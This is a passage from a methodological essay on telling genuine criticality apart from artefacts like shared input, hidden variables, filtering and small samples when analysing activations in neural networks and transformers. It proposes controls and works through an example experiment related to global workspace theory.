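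Temperature affects the activations only through the text, so any such transition would be a property of the text and the sampling procedure together. The GPT-2 metastability study used temperatures below, near and above the proposed transition, so large differences in the text were to be expected regardless of the network's internal dynamics.

### Power laws from a shared input

Avalanches can also look critical when the units have no connections. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2015) simulated 2,000 independent units that fired at random and shared only a firing rate that drifted up and down. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 1.47 and 1.9, close to the 3/2 and 2 of a critical branching process.

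The duration exponent follows from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the probability that no unit fires in a given step. If the shared rate changes slowly, $x$ is almost constant during an avalanche. An avalanche of $D$ steps requires a silent step, $D$ active steps and another silent step, which has a probability of $x^2(1-x)^D$. In a large population, small values of $x$ are more common than large ones, and averaging over them gives

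$$P(D) \propto \int_0^1 x(1-x)^D\,dx = \frac{1}{(D+1)(D+2)}$$

For long avalanches, this is a power law with an exponent of 2. The result hardly depends on how the rate drifts, as long as the rate sometimes comes close to zero.

These units did fail the stricter exponent test. Their size and duration exponents imply a $\gamma$ of 1.9, but Touboul and Destexhe measured 1.4. However, untrained networks can pass that test, and the review *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* finds no clear evidence that passing is either necessary or sufficient for criticality in the brain.

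Priesemann and Shriki (2018), in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality*, used an even simpler input with four firing rates in the ratio 1:2:5:10. Each rate lasted 250,000 steps, and the average across all four was one event per step. An avalanche has about a 1 in 10 million chance of lasting more than 10 steps at the lowest rate and a 32% chance at the highest. Durations fall off exponentially within each period, but the pooled durations resemble a power law over almost two orders of magnitude.

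When Priesemann and Shriki shuffled the events in time, the approximate power law disappeared. This happened because shuffling removed the slow changes in rate, so it isn't evidence that the original activity was critical. Two other checks were better at distinguishing the activity from a critical process. Average avalanche size grew in direct proportion to duration, rather than as its square. The distributions also changed markedly when they grouped the activity into longer time steps, whereas those of a nearly critical branching process hardly changed.

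Combining recordings can have the same effect as changing the rate. Priesemann and Shriki found that avalanche sizes from 12 macaque recording sessions followed a power law when the sessions were added together, but not in any single session. Researchers who study language models often combine results from different prompts, which creates the same risk.

Several hidden causes can together produce more elaborate signs of criticality. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, modelled recordings of more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. In the recordings, the variance of the activity of groups of $K$ neurons grew as about $K^{1.4}$, where the exponent would be 1 for independent neurons and 2 for perfectly synchronised ones. They simulated 1,024 units with no direct connections,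 driven by ten slowly varying hidden variables, and got almost the same exponent. Three other exponents were also close to the measured values.

The simulation produced the signatures across a wide range of settings, as long as it had at least about five hidden variables and at least half of the units responded to them. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023) later found in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* that hidden variables can also produce critical-looking avalanches without fine-tuned parameters.

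A language model has many possible shared causes of this kind. Topic, writing style and switches between prose and code can each affect thousands of units over hundreds of tokens. Power-law avalanches across tokens could therefore come from the text, even if the units had little effect on one another.

An intervention can help separate these explanations. In a critical network, small disturbances set off avalanches of widely varying sizes, while in a set of unconnected units a disturbance stays where it started. Priesemann and Shriki conclude that recordings alone can't always distinguish the two, because the outside input to the unconnected units could come from a critical system. In a transformer, a researcher can introduce such a disturbance while holding the text fixed.

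### The dispute over critical brains

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains are critical. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) argues that many studies equate scale invariance, the absence of a typical size, with criticality. The relation between avalanche exponents follows from scale invariance alone, so it can't distinguish the two. The exponents measured in brains also vary between studies and often depend on the activity threshold and the time step.

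Sipling and colleagues propose that power laws come from resources that neurons use up quickly and recover slowly, such as chemical energy, so that the level of these resources reflects past activity. In one simulation, power-law avalanches appeared when the timescale of the resources was between about 25 and 82 times that of neural activity, rather than at a single critical value. To test this explanation, they suggest using a drug to slow energy production in cultured neurons. If the culture is at a critical point, its power laws should soon give way to exponential distributions. If their explanation is right, the power laws should persist over a wide range of doses.

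*Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (Beggs, 2022), the best-known defence, predates this critique. It responds to Touboul and Destexhe, who had objected that a standard model of the cortex showed no peak in mutual information near its phase transition. Beggs found that the peak does appear if random input doesn't drive the model too strongly.

According to Sipling and colleagues, Beggs also holds that signs of criticality in real neural systems must come from collective behaviour, include correlations over long periods and support information processing. Unconnected units fail the first requirement. Sipling and colleagues reply that slow resources meet all three without a critical point. Their case is weaker for information processing than for the other two, because it relies on computing methods that use a similar kind of memory, which are only indirect evidence about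 brains.

Other defenders question whether outside input matters so much. *The fractal brain*, a review, argues that the cortex has its own ongoing activity, which sensory input merely perturbs. Priesemann and Shriki point out that researchers have found signs of criticality even in isolated cultures, which receive no sensory input. If input from another brain area causes the slow changes, something must still produce them in that area.

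Hidden variables and criticality might also describe the same system. *Measurement effects on critical scaling in neural systems* suggests that interactions between neurons can produce a few slow variables. A statistical model would represent these as hidden causes, even though they came from the network itself.

The defence based on spontaneous activity doesn't apply to a transformer, which has no activity without a text to process. The text determines every activation when the model processes existing text. During generation, the model and the sampling procedure produce the input together, so the closest counterpart to an isolated culture of neurons is the loop formed by both. A researcher who finds power laws in that loop would still have to show that they don't just reflect the structure of the language it produces.

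### Choices in the analysis

Averaging many units into one signal can hide the difference between critical and non-critical activity. Touboul and Destexhe simulated the electrical signal that an electrode would pick up from 5,000 neurons and counted its peaks as events. Avalanche durations followed similar power laws whether the neurons fired irregularly, fired in partly synchronised bursts or had no connections. The exponent varied with the time step. Averaging a layer's activations produces the same type of signal, so it needs a comparison with the average of unconnected units.

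Ignoring the order of events can also limit what an analysis detects. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (Simões, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) fitted statistical models to the activity of rat cortex cultures. The models reproduced how often electrodes were active together but not the sequence of activity over time. They showed equally strong signs of criticality for normal cultures and for cultures that a drug had made overactive, but none for cultures with suppressed activity. This type of analysis can therefore show that a network isn't too quiet, but not whether it is critical or overactive.

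Recording only a small sample of units can make one long avalanche look like several short ones. If a researcher records 32 of 1,024 units and 10 are active at some step, there is a 73% chance that all 10 are outside the sample. The step then looks silent, and the avalanche appears to end there. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of units would show how much the exponents depend on the sample size.

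Too few texts can create a false plateau. Estimates of mutual information are biased upwards, because chance makes some pairs of tokens look related. For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and $n$ texts, Kühn and Rosenow give the bias for unrelated tokens as approximately

$$\frac{(v-1)^2}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With a vocabulary of 16 tokens and a sample of 10,000 texts, this bias is 0.016 bits at every distance. Once the real correlation falls below that level, the curve flattens and looks like long-range order. With 20 million texts, the bias is only about 0.00001 bits. It grows with the square of the vocabulary size, which is one reason to group words into a few categories. Short texts cause a different problem, because in a 500-token text, a correlation that fades over 5,000 tokens is almost indistinguishable from one that never fades.

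Narrow filters can make unrelated channels look synchronised. A filter that keeps only rhythms with periods of 10 to 12 tokens turns any noise into a fairly regular wave. Two such waves stay roughly in step for about 60 tokens before they drift apart, because the filter gives them nearly the same frequency, so a 256-token recording would contain only about four independent stretches. Surrogate data are a fair comparison only if the researcher passes them through the same filter.

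The width of a layer also changes scores. The chance level of metastability, for example, is 0.014 for a layer of 1,024 units but 0.007 for one of 4,096. If researchers recorded every unit, the larger model would seem half as metastable even if neither model's units were coordinated. Width also affects where the edge of chaos lies and how often a layer is completely silent.

### Controls and what they rule out

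No single control can rule out all these explanations. The table shows what a researcher can conclude if a difference between two conditions remains after each control is applied.

| Control | What the researcher can rule out | What could still explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replay one fixed text in every condition | Differences in the generated text, including every effect of sampling temperature | The text may be more familiar to one model than to another |
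| Give the same text to an untrained network | Architecture and the raw statistics of the input | Text statistics that the trained network has learned |
| Shuffle the words of the text | Word frequencies alone | The trained model's reaction to unnatural text |
| Phase-randomise the activations | The power spectrum of each channel | Any feature of the text that affects more than the spectrum |
| Match the entropy of the next-token probabilities | How predictable the text is on average | Topic, style and the way predictability varies within the text |
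| Record the same number of units | Chance levels that depend on width | Differences in how networks spread information over their units |

Replaying a fixed text shows whether a difference in signatures comes from temperature, and it isolates the direct effect of damage to a model. It is less conclusive for comparing two separately trained models, since one may have seen similar texts more often during training.

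An untrained network controls for architecture but not for learned text statistics, such as which words are common, which words follow one another and how long topics last. Any of these could raise a complexity score without contributing to the property relevant to a theory of consciousness. For example, the phase transition in Pythia was absent from the untrained network but present in a network that mostly repeated one word.

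Training data can change how a network works even when the architecture is fixed. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2 on different cellular automata, which are rows of zeros and ones that change according to a simple rule. Each row depends only on the one before it, so the networks did not need earlier rows to predict the next. But networks trained on rules with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity gave more attention to the ten most recent rows (correlation 0.66). A single untrained network could not account for these differences.

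A better baseline for learned statistics is a network with the same architecture trained on artificial text, which could have the word frequencies and short-range patterns of real language but no meaning. If this network scores as high as one trained on real text, those statistics are enough to explain the score. Training such a baseline is practical for small models but not for the largest ones.

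Phase randomisation removes the correlations between channels if each channel's phases are shifted independently, but preserves them if the same random shifts are applied to every channel. Comparing the two versions helps to show whether a score depends on relationships between channels. Neither version is useful for testing the detrended fluctuation exponent, which depends almost entirely on the power spectrum. Phase randomisation preserves that spectrum, so the exponent hardly changes.

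### An example from start to finish

Suppose that a researcher uses global workspace theory to predict that a model's middle layers have more varied activity when it works out a solution than when it copies one. Asking the model to do each task would produce texts that differ in wording, length and predictability. A better design uses the same solution in both conditions:

1. Collect 200 mathematics problems with written solutions of about 500 tokens.
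2. Prepare two texts for each problem, both ending with the problem and its solution. Begin the copying version with an extra copy of the same solution, and the solving version with an equally long solution to a different problem.
3. Run both texts through the model and record the same 256 units of a middle layer, but only during the final solution.
4. Convert each unit's activations to zeros and ones, using the same threshold in both versions. Calculate the Lempel-Ziv complexity for several random orders of the units and average the results.
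5. Subtract the copying score from the solving score for each problem.

The final 500 tokens are identical and in the same positions, so neither their wording nor the sampling temperature can cause a difference in complexity. If complexity averaged 0.55 for solving and 0.45 for copying, the researcher would look for simpler explanations of the 0.10 gap.

The comparison should include an untrained network run on the same pairs of texts. If that network also shows a gap of about 0.10, the different openings are enough to produce a gap of that size without training.

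Next, the researcher shuffles the tokens of each solution, using the same new order wherever that solution appears. The model can still copy in the copying version, but the solving version no longer contains a meaningful solution. If the gap in score between the two versions stayed the same size, that would suggest the score reflects whether the model can copy rather than whether it is solving a problem.

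Predictability is the most serious rival explanation, because a model that can copy is nearly certain of each next token. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison on only the problems where average next-token entropy is almost equal in the two versions, which will mostly be easy ones. If there are too few such problems, the experiment can't separate the effect of solving from the effect of uncertainty, and the researcher needs a copying task with less predictable text.

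Dividing each score by the score of a phase-randomised version of the same activity tests whether the scores differ during copying only because activity changes more slowly. To repeat the experiment on a wider model, the researcher would again record 256 randomly chosen units, repeating the random selection several times.

To test whether learned text statistics explain the gap, the researcher could also train two small models with the same architecture, one on problems with their correct solutions and the other on problems paired with solutions to different problems. Both would learn the vocabulary and style of mathematics, but only the first would be trained on examples of how a solution follows from a problem. A similar gap in both models would suggest that vocabulary and style produce it.

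A gap that passed all these tests would be associated with solving problems, but not yet with a workspace. To test for a link to a workspace, the researcher could remove the component thought to act as one. Global workspace theory predicts that this would shrink the gap more than removing an equally large component from the same layer whose removal affects the model's accuracy just as much.
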